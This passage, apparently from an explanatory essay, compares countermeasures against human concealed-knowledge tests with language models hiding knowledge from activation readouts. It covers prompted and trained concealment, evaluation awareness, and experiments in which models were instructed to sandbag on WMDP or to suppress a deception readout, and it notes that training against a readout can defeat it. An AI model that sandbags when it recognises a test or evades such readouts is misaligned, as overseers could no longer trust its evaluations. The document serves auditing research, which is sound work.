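An examiner can make resistance harder by recording several measures at once. A suspect who recalls exciting memories may defeat the skin conductance measure, but his breathing may still reveal what he knows. Ben-Shakhar adds that combining a forced choice test with bodily measures can improve detection. Making himself sweat doesn't help a suspect make his guesses on the forced choice test look random.

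Another defence is to redesign the task. In the original P300 test, people answer "no" to the critical item and the decoys, and "yes" to a target item learned beforehand. Watching for the target draws attention away from the critical item and weakens the response to it. In 2008 J. P. Rosenfeld's laboratory, the source of most P300 studies, introduced the Complex Trial Protocol, which splits each trial in two. The person first sees the critical item or a decoy and presses a key to confirm seeing it. A second or two later, they see a string of digits and press one key for 11111 and another for any other string. The digit task keeps the person alert without drawing attention away from the critical item.

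Lukács, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol*, tested it on 60 people. For the 46 "guilty" participants, the critical item was their own family name among six unfamiliar ones. Of these, 31 used countermeasures, silently saying a word to make two of the decoys stand out. Some followed the technique from earlier studies and others a simplified version. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from innocent people, depending on whether the researchers compared the critical item with all the decoys or only with the one that drew the strongest response:

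| Group | Compared with all decoys | Compared with the strongest decoy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No countermeasures | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Earlier technique | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Simplified technique | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Making two names stand out can raise the strongest decoy a lot but raises the average of all six much less. The protocol resisted countermeasures well only when the comparison used that average. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 is 0.60 to 0.95. Detecting knowledge of a mock crime would also be harder than detecting people's own names.

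In a searching test, the strongest response would have pointed to a decoy for 13 of the 31 people who used countermeasures, compared with one of the 15 who didn't. An examiner looking for a bomb could get a clear result and send the police to the wrong place.

Knappe and colleagues' analysis of 54 sets of P300 results supports the two-part protocol, but less firmly than they recommend it. According to their statistical model, countermeasures in a mock crime reduce *d* from 1.30 to 0.25 with the original protocol, but leave it at about 1.3 with the two-part one. The confidence interval for the two-part protocol's protective effect runs from 0.03 to 2.19, so the effect could be very small. Only two of the 54 sets came from tests of countermeasures against the two-part protocol after a mock crime, and their results were 0.53 and 2.80.

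### Hiding by prompt and hiding by training

A language model can't disrupt the test by biting its tongue, as a person can, but a prompt can tell it to hide what it knows, or further training can change its weights so that it hides its answers. Dingeto's readout still found most of the concealed answers in both cases, but nobody had designed the training to evade the readout. Training a model against the readout itself can stop the readout from detecting what the model knows.

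These three cases call for different levels of trust, but an examiner can't use the model's answers to tell which case applies. A suspect has to resist during the test, so the examiner may notice, whereas a model's training takes place beforehand.

### Controlling activations on request

A model might not need special training to resist the test if it could change its own activations when asked. Anthropic researchers found that Claude models can do this to some extent, and in 2026 other researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They told each model to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "mirrors", and measured how strongly the activations represented that word.

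Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, the models often still represented it slightly more strongly than unrelated words. The effect did not clearly grow with model size. The researchers therefore suspect that it comes from a simple mechanism, in which the instruction marks the word as worth attending to, rather than from the model's insight into its own workings.

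They also tested whether two of the models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, could use this control to evade a readout for deception. They prompted the models to answer WMDP questions wrongly and general-knowledge questions normally. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 74% to 22%. They then added one of three instructions. In one of these, they told the model about the readout and asked it to suppress the signal. The models kept sandbagging, and the readout worked about as well as before or better at every layer tested.

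This evidence is reassuring about prompts that ask a model to beat a readout, but it is narrow. It covers only two models, and the readout was meant to detect deception rather than recognition of an answer. More capable models may also have finer control over what the readout measures. An examiner could easily repeat the experiment on the model under test, using questions that model has already answered openly.

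### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. It might answer a dangerous question correctly for an ordinary user and wrongly for an examiner. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

Several groups have found that a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained readouts on Llama 3.3 70B, and the best had an AUROC of 0.83. Another reached 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length. When they applied this second readout to four existing sets of deception tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as test-like, with 94% for a sandbagging set. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the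 finding to 35 open models. The highest AUROC, 0.86, came from a model with only about a billion parameters, and in most models the signal was clearest before the middle layer.

Models rarely mention in their answers that they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a readout of the best layer's activations separated test prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But when GPT-5.4 checked the models' replies to an honesty test for signs that they knew they were being tested, it found none in at least 93.9% of the replies. The readout's score for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the reply would contain such a sign. An examiner who searches a model's replies for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases in which its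 activations register a test.

This kind of readout may only detect exam-like wording. Test questions differ in style from real users' messages, and a model could register the difference without recognizing that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found the signal even in models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, although that training strengthened it. The distinction may matter little to an examiner, because if exam-like wording is enough to trigger sandbagging, the score will be too low whether or not the model recognizes the test.

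In another experiment, rewording the questions exposed sandbagging without access to the models' activations. A researcher rewrote WMDP biology questions to read either like a formal test or like an ordinary user's message, with informal spelling and punctuation. Three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were instructed to answer wrongly if a question looked like part of a developer's pre-release test. Their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower on the formal versions than on the casual ones. Without those instructions, the wording made little difference to accuracy.

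The models had instructions to respond to exactly the cue the researcher varied, so a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to catch. The method also does not combine easily with a recognition test, which presents a list of options. The researcher used open-ended questions because early trials suggested that models treated any such list as a test, however casual the wording.

An examiner can still combine the two methods. Without the trigger for a hidden ability, the examiner may still learn from casual questions that the model knows the answers. The examiner can then ask formally, with options, and use the readout to check whether the correct one still stands out. This second step may still work if the model recognises the test, since Dingeto's readout worked on models that were already hiding their answers.

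Changing the prompt's wording may also restore performance better than changing the model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on WMDP, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line suggesting real use to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. Pushing the activations along the readout's direction recovered less than 5%. Strengthening individual features found by a sparse autoencoder recovered at most 25%, and one of the more effective features was labelled as Japanese emoticons, so a feature that restores performance may have nothing to do with testing or deception.

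### What an auditor may claim

Dingeto limits the method's safety claim to models that nobody has trained to evade the readout. An auditor therefore needs to know the model's training history, especially whether anyone used this readout or a similar one while training the model or choosing between versions of it. Such use would make the readout less trustworthy, even if the developer had a good reason for it.

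A positive result depends less on this history. If the correct options are far above the unknown-item baseline, and the other controls work, the model probably recognises them even if someone tried to hide it. Lukács and colleagues similarly conclude that, in people, a critical item that draws a stronger response than every decoy is convincing evidence, but one that doesn't may only mean the person used countermeasures.

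A readout that shows no recognition is evidence of missing knowledge only if the auditor can rule out that the model was trained against the readout. A developer testing its own model may have complete training records. An outside auditor has to rely on what the developer discloses, and should say so in the report. If an unknown person has modified a model and posted it online, there may be no records at all. The auditor can then report that the readout showed no recognition, but not that the model lacks the knowledge.
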